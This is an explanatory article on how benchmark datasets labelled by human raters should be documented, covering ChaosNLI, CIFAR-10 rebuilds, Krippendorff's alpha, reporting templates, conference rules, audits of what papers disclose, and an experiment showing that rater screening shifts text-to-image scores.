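# Documenting how a benchmark dataset was collected so that others can repeat it and use it correctly

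## What a benchmark's collection procedure consists of, and three ways to repeat it

A benchmark dataset is a fixed set of items, such as questions, images or pairs of answers, with a rule for scoring responses to them. Researchers use benchmarks to measure and compare AI systems. A program can check the answers to some benchmarks, but many others rely on people to decide what the right answer to each item is, or which of two answers is better. These people are called raters (papers also use annotators, evaluators or labellers). The answer that the benchmark finally treats as correct for an item is its reference label.

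To produce reference labels, benchmark developers decide who may rate, what instructions to give raters, what to show them on the screen, whose answers to discard, and how to combine the rest. If they publish these decisions, other researchers can repeat the collection, and people who use the benchmark can tell what a score on it means.

### One benchmark from start to finish

Natural language inference is a convenient example because the task is easy to state. The rater reads a short context and a statement, then says whether the statement is definitely correct given the context (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) built ChaosNLI, a dataset of such judgments, and described nearly every step of the process in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*.

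They began by choosing items. An older benchmark, SNLI, already had five votes on each item in its development set of about 10,000 items, and its reference label was the majority of the five. Nie and colleagues took the 1,514 items on which only three of the five raters had backed the majority. (They did the same with a sister benchmark and added a third set, but the SNLI part is enough to follow.)

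They recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid up to 50 cents for ten items. Candidates first answered five easy items, on each of which at least 95% of an earlier group of 50 people had agreed. One wrong answer disqualified a candidate, and 39.9% of candidates failed.

The instructions defined the three answers, gave a worked example, told raters to pick the best option when unsure, and warned that an automatic detector would estimate their accuracy. Raters then practised on 10 to 12 more easy items. The system showed them the correct label after each mistake and rejected anyone who scored below 75%.

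The interface showed raters one multiple-choice question at a time to limit mental load. The median rater spent about ten seconds on each item. About one in ten items was an easy question disguised as a regular one, and the system blocked raters who scored below 75% on these or missed four in a row. Practice and monitoring together removed another 14.1% of raters.

That left 1,639 people and 100 raw votes for each item. A raw vote is one rater's judgment of one item before anyone filters or combines it. Nie and colleagues then applied an aggregation rule, which turns several votes into one label. They used majority vote but also kept the full distribution of votes. The last step is to score models on how often their answers match the majority label and how closely their probabilities match the distribution.

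The new majority differed from the old one on 25% of these items, or 3.8% of the whole development set. In one such item, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original raters chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 new raters chose neutral and seven chose entailment. Most of that shift probably comes from counting 100 people instead of five, but the new raters also had their own screening and instructions, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

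If Nie and colleagues had released only the final labels, the headphones item would read "neutral", and another item, about a person gliding under a parachute, would read "entailment" with no sign that its votes had split 50 to 50. Nobody could recount the votes under a different rule, measure how far raters agreed, or check whether a few people produced most of the odd answers. Nor could anyone discover that the models had near-perfect accuracy where people agree and did barely better than guessing where they do not. Nie and colleagues could pick out the contested items only because SNLI came with its five separate votes.

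### Three ways to repeat the work

Another team can redo part or all of such a collection, and which documents it needs depends on how much it redoes.

In a re-analysis, the team recomputes a result from the original raw votes. It needs those votes, each labeled with an item code and an anonymous rater code, plus the aggregation rule and the rules for excluding raters. To test whether the exclusion rules affected the result, it also needs the votes that the makers excluded.

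In a repeat collection, the team gathers new votes on the same items by the same procedure. It needs the items, the guidelines, the practice items and tests, and the interface. It also needs to know how the makers found and paid raters and how many votes they collected per item. The original raw votes are also useful for comparison.

Relabeling a benchmark's existing items does not always repeat its collection procedure. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, gathered 511,400 judgments on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Their raters saw an image and clicked one of ten labels. The original raters, who were paid students, each received a class and a set of images found under matching search terms, and removed the images that did not belong. Because these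 are different tasks, a disagreement between the two sets of labels is weak evidence of whether the original procedure is repeatable.

Rebuilding a dataset repeats the most of the original procedure. The team makes new items as well as new labels, so it also needs to know where the original items came from and how the makers selected them. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, did this for the CIFAR-10 test set. They had the original instruction sheet for the students and the source of the images, a collection of 80 million small images filed by search keyword. They recovered the keyword for each CIFAR-10 image by finding its exact duplicate in that collection.

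The keywords mattered because the most common one in the airplane class was "stealth_bomber", so a team that collected ordinary airliners would have built a different test. One researcher then took the student's role and chose about 9,000 candidates, and a second took the original researchers' role and filtered them down to about 2,000 images. Even so, widely used models that had scored about 93% on the old test set scored about 85% on the new one, though their ranking barely changed. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) repeats the exercise on ImageNet, a much larger image benchmark, and reports drops of 11% to 14%, again with little change in ranking. Scores on a rebuilt dataset are therefore not interchangeable with scores on the original, even when the documentation is good.

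These three activities need plain names because the usual terms are used inconsistently. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) describes three conflicting usages. Some researchers treat "reproduce" and "replicate" as synonyms, some use "reproduce" for rerunning the original data and code and "replicate" for work with new data, and others do the reverse. The paper cites a review that found 34 definitions and interpretations, and a conference survey in which only 32% of respondents said they could tell the terms apart.

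In 2020, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated". Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), "reproduced" means that another team got the result with the original team's materials, and "replicated" means that it used its own. The same word can therefore have opposite meanings on badges from early and late 2020. Recht and colleagues call their rebuilt test set a reproducibility study, but many other authors would call it a replication.

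Belz, Shimorina and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* that existing definitions of reproducibility leave the status of human evaluations and recreated datasets unclear. Their search found 47 papers with "reproduce" or "replicate" in the title, and they set aside 12, most of which were about reproducing annotations or data. The terms re-analysis, repeat collection and rebuilt dataset are simpler, and "replication" can refer loosely to any of the three.

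Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, takes stricter definitions from metrology, the science of measurement. Repeatability is how closely measurements match under the same conditions, and reproducibility is how closely they match under changed ones, so neither can be assessed unless someone has recorded the conditions. Her example is an ancient neck ring in the British Museum, for which seven weighings range from 87.2 to 92 grams. Without the catalogue's note that conservators cleaned off dirt and corrosion in 1991, the spread would look like careless weighing. Votes on a benchmark item are also a kind of measurement, and their conditions include the guidelines, the interface and the choice of raters.

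### Measuring agreement

Before relying on a set of votes, most people want to know how far the raters agreed. Raw percentages mislead, because two people who answer at random will still agree some of the time. A common correction is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the share of vote pairs on the same item that differ. Expected disagreement is the share that would differ if the same votes were assigned to the items at random. Alpha is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they disagree systematically.

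*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. Two raters, Meg and Owen, each rate ten items 1 or 0. Here, 1 can stand for "offensive" and 0 for "not offensive". Meg gives a 1 to items 2 and 9, and Owen gives a 1 to items 1, 2, 3 and 6. All their other ratings are 0.

Meg and Owen differ on items 1, 3, 6 and 9, so observed disagreement is 4/10, or 0.400. Expected disagreement is the chance that two votes drawn at random from all 20 (14 zeros and 6 ones) differ, which is (2 × 14 × 6) ÷ (20 × 19) = 168/380, or 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.400/0.442 = 0.095, so although they agreed on six of the ten items, they did hardly better than chance. Social scientists commonly ask for an alpha of at least 0.8, and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8.

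Krippendorff's alpha also works with more than two raters, with missing votes and with rating scales, where a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. For a rating scale, the person computing alpha has to choose how much the size of a disagreement counts. For one set of 40 votes from four raters, Krippendorff gets 0.743 when every mismatch counts the same and 0.849 when larger gaps count for more. Readers therefore need to know which version of alpha a paper used.

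When a label is rare, alpha can also be low despite high raw agreement, and changing a single label can shift it considerably. If two raters each mark 8 of 100 texts as offensive, and only 3 texts are marked by both, they agree on 90% of the texts but alpha is 0.32. Changing one rater's "not offensive" to match the other's "offensive" raises alpha to 0.42. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports four studies in which fewer than 14% of labels were positive. In each, raw agreement was above 85% and alpha was below 0.45.

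### What low agreement can mean

Suppose Meg and Owen were rating for a real benchmark. Their alpha of 0.095 could arise in any of three ways, and the makers should respond differently to each. If the instructions didn't specify whether a quoted insult counts as offensive and each rater guessed, the makers should rewrite the guidelines. If Owen was clicking through to get paid, they should replace him. If both raters read clear instructions carefully and still differ about what is offensive, the makers should keep both answers as they are.

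Most writers accept that all three causes of disagreement are common. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) lists confusing instructions, unreliable platforms, and differences in annotators' skill and effort among the causes. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) adds that an item may have several valid readings. Researchers call this last kind of disagreement human label variation, and *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) treats it as meaningful information about how people interpret an item.

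*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compared or scored AI answers. People disagreed on more than 30% of the items, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. This is evidence against treating every split vote as a mistake, though the share caused by error surely varies with the task and with how carefully the makers ran the collection.

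The causes of disagreement between raters are hard to identify from their votes alone. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses a statistical model in which each vote depends on the raters' shared reading of the item, a stable difference in how the individual rater reads it, and error. If each rater votes only once on each item, the individual difference and the error can't be told apart.

One remedy is to ask the same person again. Someone with a settled view should give the same answer, while someone who was confused or careless often will not. *Consistency is Key* (2023) tested this with 50 high-disagreement items from each of four language datasets. Sixteen raters judged every item twice, two weeks apart. Two different raters gave the same answer 66.7% of the time on average, and a rater matched their own earlier answer only 74.2% of the time.

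The researchers then had two experts classify the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, to see whether the pattern of repeated votes predicted the category. It did not, and the experts hardly agreed on the categories (agreement scores ran from 0.02 to 0.47 across the four tasks). The study was small and used items already known to be contentious. But it suggests that no formula applied to the votes can distinguish these categories on its own, and that a reader also has to see what the raters saw.

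High agreement needs the same check. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally* warns that raters can agree with one another while all misinterpreting the guidelines. A reader needs the guidelines to notice this.

### Four items and two purposes

Across the literature, requests for documentation centre on four things:

- the rater guidelines, meaning the written instructions on what to judge and how to settle hard cases
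- the training material, meaning the examples, practice items, tests and feedback that raters got
- the details of the interface
- the raw votes

The lists vary, and several groups have turned theirs into reporting templates. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, gives full marks for annotation only if the makers document detailed guidelines, information about the raters, quality control, agreement between raters and possible biases. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) recommends documenting the guidelines, the infrastructure raters used and how labels were checked.

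A loose description of the guidelines is usually not enough. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a study of papers from 2018 to 2025, does not count guidelines as available if a paper describes them only informally.

One purpose of documenting the procedure is to let others repeat it. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) calls access to the guidelines crucial for reproducibility and for judging the quality of the annotation. The training material matters too, because raters may learn a standard from the system's corrections during practice that isn't in the written guidelines.

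The other purpose is correct use, which matters to far more people, since few users of a benchmark will ever repeat its collection. *Toxic language detection* (2023), a review of Arabic datasets, repeats the recommendation that makers publish their guidelines so that others can see what a dataset contains and reuse it. For example, the one-page CIFAR-10 instruction sheet told the students to reject cartoons and any picture with two roughly equally prominent objects, to keep odd viewpoints, and to treat wrongly including an image as a worse mistake than wrongly excluding one. A developer who wants a model to recognise vehicles in crowded street photographs can see from these instructions that a high CIFAR-10 score is weak evidence that the model will do this well.

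## Choosing a reporting template, and what papers disclose in practice

Benchmark makers who want to publish their collection procedure can use an existing template. Since 2018, researchers have written several for documenting datasets and human evaluations, and some conferences now require authors to fill one in. Some templates cover rating work more fully than others, and most papers disclose much less than the fuller ones call for.

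A template helps mainly because researchers have many decisions to remember. *On the State of Reporting in Crowdsourcing Experiments* (2021) lists the choices they make when they move an experiment onto a crowdsourcing platform, including the interface, the training examples, the number of items each person sees, the pay and the checks for careless work. None of these has one standard implementation, so two teams working from the same one-line description can end up running different tasks.

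### Six templates

*Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues first released in 2018, is modeled on the sheets that describe the properties of electronic components. Dataset makers answer questions about why they built the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and labeled it, who collected the data and how those people were compensated, what the dataset is for and who maintains it. No question calls for the instructions that raters followed. The makers do have to state whether they kept the raw data alongside the cleaned and labeled version, but "raw data" here most naturally means the original texts or images, so they could answer in full without mentioning raters' votes.

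*Data Statements for NLP* (Emily Bender and Batya Friedman, 2018) proposes a template for datasets used in natural language processing (software for handling text and speech), so that users know whose language a dataset contains and who labeled it. A data statement gives the age, gender, native language and similar characteristics of the speakers and the raters. This helps a user judge whether the raters could have understood, say, posts in a regional dialect. The original version has no dedicated place for the raters' instructions, interface or votes.

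*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), by Mark Díaz and colleagues, is specifically about crowdsourced labels. Its questions follow the order of the work: how the dataset's makers formulated the task, whom they chose as raters, which platform they used and what they paid, how they analysed the labels, and how they released them. The makers have to give the exact instructions and explain how individual raters' answers relate to the final labels, but they do not have to release those answers.

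The Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS) covers experiments in which people judge the output of language systems. Anastasia Shimorina and Anya Belz published it in 2022, and Belz and Craig Thomson published version 3.0 in 2025. It has questions on how many raters took part, how the researchers found them, what training or practice they had, what they saw on the screen, the exact wording of the question they answered, and how the researchers turned responses into scores.

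A Croissant file is a small, machine-readable description of a dataset, detailed enough for software to load the data. Its core fields cover the dataset's name, licence, files and columns. Its Responsible AI (RAI) fields cover limitations, biases, intended uses and how people made the dataset. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle generate the core fields automatically, but the dataset's makers have to write the RAI fields themselves. The RAI fields are mostly prose, so a program can check that they are filled in but can't easily check whether the entries are useful.

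Benchmark cards are short summaries for someone deciding whether to use a benchmark. One example, *BenchmarkCards*, by Anna Sokol and colleagues, has entries for the purpose, data, metrics and risks, plus a short entry on annotation. Evaluation cards do a similar job for a single evaluation. The format is still developing, and NeurIPS's 2026 call for papers lists work on data cards, model cards and evaluation cards among the research it welcomes. (NeurIPS is one of the largest machine learning conferences.)

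The table shows how far each template covers the four things that a repeat collection or re-analysis needs.

| Template | Rater guidelines | Training material | Interface | Raw votes | Main reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets for Datasets | No | No | No | Partly (whether the makers kept "raw data") | People |
| Data Statements (2018) | No | No (raters' general background only) | No | No | People |
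| CrowdWorkSheets | Yes | No | Partly (the platform) | Partly (how answers relate to final labels) | People |
| HEDS | Yes | Yes, as a description | Yes | Partly (how responses become scores) | People |
| Croissant with the RAI fields NeurIPS requires | Yes, as free text | No | Partly (the platform) | No | Software and people |
| BenchmarkCards | Partly (a short entry on annotation) | No | No | No | People |

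HEDS is the best starting point for a benchmark based on human votes, since it is the only one of the six templates with questions on guidelines, training and the interface together. It describes an experiment, usually one about generated text, so the makers of an image benchmark will have to adapt some questions. They will also need a datasheet or a card for matters like licensing and maintenance.

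Makers can complete any of the six templates without releasing raw votes, so a completed form is never enough for re-analysis. They also have to release the instruction document, the screenshots, the practice items and the votes as files. Croissant has no special field for votes, but its core fields describe files and columns of any kind, so a Croissant file can point software to a table with an item code, a rater code and a vote in each row.

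### What conferences require

NeurIPS has the strictest rule, which applies to new datasets in its Evaluations and Datasets track. Authors already had to upload a Croissant file, and in 2026 the track's chairs extended the requirement to the RAI fields (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*).

The NeurIPS (2026) hosting guidelines require authors, at minimum, to describe a dataset's limitations, biases, sensitive information, validated uses and social impact, state whether the data are synthetic, and name any source datasets. Authors must also describe how people or programs made the dataset. For rating work, this means the labeling scheme, annotator instructions, quality control measures, the people and platforms involved and, where available, agreement scores. NeurIPS provides a form for these disclosures,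 the *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, whose guidance for crowdsourced work also lists the prescreening criteria, the pay, and the raters' language background and location.

Leaving the fields out can lead to rejection. An automated report shows reviewers which fields are present, and the reviewers judge whether the answers are adequate. Under NeurIPS's 2026 reviewing guidelines, authors can fix small problems when replying to reviews, but empty or placeholder text can get a paper rejected outright.

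The rule requires less documentation of rating work than it first appears to. The reviewing guidelines' list of what makes the metadata complete includes biases, limits, intended use and sensitive information, but not annotator instructions. Authors may also refer to the paper in a Croissant field if the information will not fit there. A two-sentence summary of the instructions would probably pass.

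According to NeurIPS's 2026 FAQ, authors who introduce no new data, for instance because they audit an existing benchmark, don't need a Croissant file. Authors may also keep a test set private so that it doesn't leak into models' training data, but they must describe it in the paper and follow the hosting rules for the public part of the dataset.

The other rules are checklists that authors fill in when they submit any paper. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the main NLP conferences, and its ACL Rolling Review has applied the *Responsible NLP Research checklist* to submissions since 2022. Authors who used human raters state whether they reported the full text of the instructions, including screenshots; how they recruited and paid raters; how they obtained consent; whether an ethics board reviewed the work; and the raters' basic demographic and geographic characteristics.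 The NeurIPS paper checklist, which applies across the conference, has a similar item on full instructions, screenshots and pay.

Both checklists let authors answer "no" if they give a reason. ACL Rolling Review rejects papers without review only if the authors systematically give neither a section number nor a justification. The checklists therefore call for the complete instructions and screenshots but do not enforce this, while the NeurIPS dataset rule is enforced but accepts a summary.

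Government guidance does not fill the gap. AI 800-2, a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in January 2026, is about running automated benchmark evaluations of language models rather than collecting human labels for benchmarks. The institute's guidance is also voluntary.

None of these rules requires dataset makers to release raw votes, excluded votes, or the practice items and tests given to raters. NeurIPS does require authors to make accepted datasets public, but a dataset that contains only final labels can meet that requirement.

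### What papers disclose

Two audits from 2026 measured how much of this information papers report. For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Maria Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched ACL publications from 2018 to 2025 for papers whose title or abstract contained one of 34 phrases, such as "human evaluation" or "crowdworker". Of the 1,995 papers they found, 1,603 described rating work in enough detail to code. They counted each rating task separately, since one paper may use different raters and instructions for different tasks, which gave 2,667 tasks.

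There were too many papers to read by hand. Twelve people coded 41 papers on a form with 26 categories and settled their disagreements by discussion, which cost about €6,300 in staff time. The team then gave the same form to six language models and chose Gemini 3.1 Pro, which best matched the human answers. It matched them 79.9% of the time, while two people coding independently had matched each other 79.2% of the time.

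The model did about as well as another human reader, but the average alpha was only about 0.6 in both comparisons, below the 0.667 threshold for even tentative conclusions. Whether a paper had released its guidelines was one of the harder questions, with an alpha of 0.33 between people and 0.43 between the model and the agreed answers. The totals are useful as rough rates, but the coding of any single paper may be wrong.

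Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, had a narrower scope but read the papers themselves. They studied papers in which people judged long-form generated text, such as summaries, dialogue and stories. Starting from 9,172 papers at ACL conferences, they used keywords and three language models to narrow the set to 1,891. They drew 356 of these from 2024 and 2025 conferences, and 284 qualified.

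Five readers checked the 284 papers against 37 questions. Twenty of these were core criteria, such as whether the paper gave the number of raters, the guidelines and the payment. Mei and colleagues expected most studies to report 15 or 16, since some criteria do not apply to every study. The median paper reported 7. Only five papers reported more than 13, and none reported all 20. The readers gave credit for any information on a point, so if anything these figures overstate how much the papers disclosed.

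| Detail | *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2,667 tasks) | Mei and colleagues (284 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Who the raters were, in broad terms | 90.4% | – |
| Recruitment platform | – | 35% |
| Number of items rated | 86.0% | 85% |
| Number of raters | 63% | 77% |
| Pay | 56% | 29% |
| Rater guidelines | 34.1% | 52% |
| Code or image of the interface | – | 28% |
| Training of raters | 18.7% | 22% (any quality procedure, including training) |
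| Raw votes released | Not counted | Not counted |

The high numbers in the first column are less reassuring than they look, because a paper gets credit for reporting recruitment even if it names only a broad group, such as crowdworkers, students or the authors themselves. Finding similar raters would take much more detail, and only 35% of the papers in the other audit gave any information about the recruitment platform.

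Similarly, Kunilovskaya and colleagues counted raters' expertise as reported for 86.5% of tasks, but that figure includes 1,061 tasks that the model labelled as needing no special knowledge, whether or not the paper described what the raters knew. Without those tasks, the rate is about 78%.

Pay also depends on the counting rule. The 56% includes unpaid work, such as authors labeling their own data.

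The gap between the two guideline figures, 34.1% and 52%, matters more here, because a reader could take either one as the share of papers that release guidelines. Several differences between the audits could produce it:

- **The rule for "yes".** Mei and colleagues counted any description of the task and instructions in the paper. The prompt for Gemini required something more substantial, such as a detailed appendix, a link, a cited earlier paper or a screenshot of the interface, and ruled out a paragraph in the main text.
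- **The years.** The larger audit goes back to 2018. Its rate was 20.1% for 2018–2021 and 39.8% for 2022–2025, so restricting it to recent papers closes about a third of the gap.
- **The kind of paper.** The smaller audit covers only evaluations of generated text. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers document such evaluations less fully than dataset construction, so this difference should have made the 52% lower, not higher.
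- **The reader.** Mei and colleagues also tried a language model on the guidelines question. It matched their human readers on only 50% of 125 papers, and they did not use its answers.

The looser rule is probably the main reason for the higher figure. Even 34.1% likely overstates how often someone could repeat the task from the guidelines. The human coders were to answer "yes" only if a person could realistically redo the work from what the paper provided, but the model's prompt allowed "yes" for a broken link.

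In the larger audit, teams that collected judgments to build a dataset were substantially more likely to report quality control, recruitment and pay than teams that collected them to evaluate a model. Purpose predicted reporting much better than publication year. A benchmark paper is therefore likely to be better documented than the average in the table, though the audit does not give separate rates for each detail.

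*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* found similarly mixed results. Klie and colleagues read 591 papers that introduced text datasets and judged how well the makers had managed quality through practices such as agreement, adjudication and validation. They rated the majority good or excellent and about 30% subpar. They could judge only from what each paper reported, so a team's rating depended on its write-up and could be higher or lower than its work deserved.

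The 2026 audits do not represent all AI research. Both cover only ACL publications, and the larger one's keyword search favours papers that mention human raters in the title or abstract. Kunilovskaya and colleagues compared their set with a random sample from the same venues and years. Where the rates differed significantly, the gap averaged about five percentage points and reached 18, with no consistent direction. They still warn that their rates may be optimistic. In 2023, researchers in the ReproHum project had already found that they could not repeat many published human evaluations, partly because the papers left out essential details.

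### Working out a Reportage Score

To compare papers and years, Kunilovskaya and colleagues combined their categories into one number, which they call the Reportage Score:

Reportage Score = attributes reported ÷ attributes applicable

The denominator changes with the task. A study with one rater per item, for example, does not lose marks for failing to report agreement.

Their prompt for the models includes an invented record that is easy to score. In it, 50 workers on Mechanical Turk label 10,000 posts for hate speech, with three workers per post, and a majority vote decides each label. The paper reports that the workers were native speakers, and it states where they lived, how they were screened, and what they earned. It also reports a kappa (another chance-corrected measure of agreement) of 0.62. It does not release the guidelines or mention any training.

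| Attributes | Applicable | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Expected for every task | 10 | 6 |
| Raters' background (counted because the topic is subjective) | 5 | 1 |
| Agreement, workload, screening and adjudication | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | 12 |

The ten attributes in the top row are guidelines, recruitment, training, expertise, language proficiency, education, number of raters, number of items, pay and filtering of votes after collection. The paper does not report guidelines, training or education. The record has no entry for filtering, so it defaults to "no". Expertise counts as reported because the task needs only general knowledge. The paper gives the workers' country of residence but not their age, gender, country of origin or political orientation.

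The bottom row excludes one attribute, the number of items per rater. The paper does not give this number, but readers can work out the average from the other figures (3 × 10,000 ÷ 50 = 600), so the rules do not penalise the omission.

The score is 12 ÷ 20 = 0.60. The rules are unclear about when adjudication applies to a task like this one, and leaving it out would give 11 ÷ 19 = 0.58.

The example also shows that the score does not measure whether a collection is repeatable. Every attribute has the same weight, so publishing the guidelines would raise the score to 13 ÷ 20 = 0.65, and publishing the workers' ages instead would raise it just as much. Raw votes are not among the 21 attributes, and the interface counts only when a screenshot helps show that the guidelines are available. A paper could therefore score 1.0 and still leave others unable to recount any label. The score is more useful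 for following trends across thousands of tasks.

### Did the ACL checklist help?

Kunilovskaya and colleagues used the score to test whether reporting improved when the ACL checklist arrived in 2022. Comparing the average before and after would not be enough, because scores were already rising. They used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend line before an event and allows it to change afterwards:

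score = a + b × year + c × (2022 or later) + d × year × (2022 or later)

Here b is the earlier trend, c is any sudden jump in 2022, and d is any change in slope from then on. If the checklist had worked quickly, c should be large, and if it had worked gradually, d should be positive.

They found neither. Scores rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, rose modestly in 2022, and then rose more slowly than before. The team concluded there was no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement.

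The comparison does not establish that the checklist had no effect or slowed progress. It depends on the assumption that scores would otherwise have kept rising along a straight line based on only four years of data. Scores might have levelled off anyway, since they cannot go above 1 and the easiest gains may have come first. There is also no comparison group of similar conferences that did not adopt a checklist.

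The timing is also unclear. The ACL checklist drew largely on the one NeurIPS introduced in 2021, so many authors may have changed their habits before ACL's took effect, and some types of study did improve sharply around 2021. ACL's conferences also adopted the new checklist at different times.

A change in the mix of papers cannot fully explain why scores levelled off. After 2022, far more papers used people to evaluate model output, the type of work that authors document least, and this could have lowered the average. But scores for dataset construction levelled off at about the same time.

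The trends for individual attributes don't clearly show whether the checklist improved reporting either. Between 2018–2021 and 2022–2025, the share of tasks with released guidelines rose from 20.1% to 39.8%, and the share with information on pay rose from 37.5% to 63.3%. The checklist covers both. But the share that gave the total number of raters also rose, from 49.5% to 68.4%, and the checklist doesn't cover that. Reporting of training, which the checklist also leaves out, rose less, from 12.9% to 21.0%.

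There is some evidence that the checklist reduced differences between conferences. Papers at EMNLP, a large NLP conference, started with much higher scores than those at ACL's annual meeting and at NAACL, its North American counterpart. After 2022, the three converged at a similar level. Their scores were already converging before then, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

A checklist that authors complete themselves may have limited effect because, as Mei and colleagues point out, nobody outside the author team validates the answers and reviewers rarely audit them. NeurIPS's dataset rule is a better test of enforcement because papers can be rejected for missing fields. Both audits stop at 2025, so neither can show whether the rule works.

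### The cost in time and space

Mei and colleagues argue that when a team relies on human judgments, readers need a baseline of information to interpret the results. The usual objection is that documentation takes up space in a paper and time that researchers would rather spend on other things. Mei and colleagues partly accept this, acknowledging that teams working on fast-changing models may reasonably put speed ahead of thorough reporting, but they say that teams that report less should state the trade-off openly.

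They show how little space this reporting needs by describing their own study in a paragraph of about 160 words. It covers the 284 papers, the five readers and their backgrounds, the training, the agreement and the analysis, while the guidelines and screenshots go in an appendix. A paragraph that short fits in almost any paper. The appendix should not be a problem either, since NeurIPS sets no page limit on appendices and ACL Rolling Review lets authors put supporting evidence in supplementary material.

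A fuller description need not be long. Kunilovskaya and colleagues reproduce passages from Janosch Haber and colleagues' 2023 study of online attacks as an example of good reporting. In a few paragraphs, Haber's team explains that it hired 14 people through the freelancing site Upwork, screened and trained them, and had three of them label each of 15,000 comments. The team also reports the raters' nationalities, languages, genders and ages, the agreement scores, and how an expert settled three-way disagreements.

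Time is a more serious burden, though it varies by item. The makers already had to give raters the guidelines and practice items, so publishing them mostly means saving and uploading files. Collecting demographic details takes extra work and can put raters' privacy at risk. Kunilovskaya and colleagues caution that reporting standards should not push researchers to collect sensitive information they do not need.

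A short summary can also be wrong. Mei and colleagues report 73% agreement and a kappa of 0.54 for yes/no questions in their model paragraph, but 81% and 0.51 in their methods section. The figures for multiple-choice questions differ by more. Readers can't tell which figures are correct without the underlying answers.

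## Recording who the raters were and how they were trained

Many papers describe their raters only in a phrase such as "experienced crowdworkers", which another team could follow and still hire quite different people. To repeat the collection, that team needs to know where the dataset's makers recruited raters, whom they rejected and what they taught the rest. In one experiment, the choice of raters changed a model's score by almost as much as the gap between the best and worst models in the same study.

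### An experiment that changed only the screening

In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) collected ratings for 200 image-caption pairs. Half of the images were photographs from COCO Captions, a dataset of captioned pictures. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, generated the other half from captions in the same dataset. Three raters on Mechanical Turk scored each image from 1 to 5 on fidelity (whether it looks real or AI-generated) and alignment (how well it matches the caption). Each rater earned $0.04 per task and could do at most 40 tasks.

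The team posted this task four times on the same day and changed only the filters that decided who could take it. All four versions required raters to be over 18 and willing to see offensive content. The other filters were:

- **Experience:** more than 5,000 completed tasks, with at least 99% approved.
- **Location:** the US, Canada, the UK, Australia or New Zealand.
- **Skill test:** English as a first language, plus correct answers to two short quiz questions.
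- **Masters:** a status that Amazon grants to workers who perform well, by criteria that are unclear.

| Filters | Median seconds per task | Agreement (alpha): fidelity | Agreement (alpha): alignment | Stable Diffusion: fidelity | Stable Diffusion: alignment | Photographs: fidelity | Photographs: alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 12 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 3.81 | 4.63 | 4.78 | 4.94 |
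| Experience and location | 16 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 2.83 | 4.18 | 4.43 | 4.76 |
| Experience, location and skill test | 20 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 2.71 | 4.23 | 4.32 | 4.67 |
| Masters | 25 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 2.65 | 4.18 | 4.58 | 4.81 |

Stable Diffusion's mean fidelity rating fell from 3.81 with the loosest screening to 2.65 with Masters, while agreement on fidelity rose from 0.11 to 0.53. Adding the location filter alone lowered the rating by 0.98 points. Otani and colleagues suspect that the least-screened raters were not paying attention, since they worked fastest and gave the generated images much higher scores. That is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out that attentive people in different countries judge these images differently.

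The skill test improved agreement on alignment but not on fidelity. It also shrank the pool of raters so much that collection took much longer, and the team chose Masters for its main study.

The team ran each version once and averaged 300 ratings for each mean, possibly from as few as 15 raters per version. Differences of about 0.1 among the three stricter groups could easily be due to chance, but a drop of a full point is much harder to explain by chance.

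### Reusing the published scores

In the main study, Masters rated four models on 1,000 captions. Stable Diffusion scored 3.09 for fidelity, GLIDE 2.56, CogView2 2.19 and LAFITE 1.77, while real photographs scored 4.49. Raters screened only for experience gave Stable Diffusion 3.81. If another team used raters screened that way and a new model scored 3.6, it would appear to beat all four models when compared with the Masters' ratings, but it may well be worse than Stable Diffusion.

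Comparing scores with those of photographs doesn't remove the effect of rater screening, because the gap between photographs and Stable Diffusion was 0.97 points with the loosest screening and 1.93 with Masters. Using the same filter doesn't guarantee the same scores either. Masters gave Stable Diffusion 2.65 in the small experiment and 3.09 in the main study, which used a different set of images, paid $0.05 per task and let each rater do up to 250 tasks.

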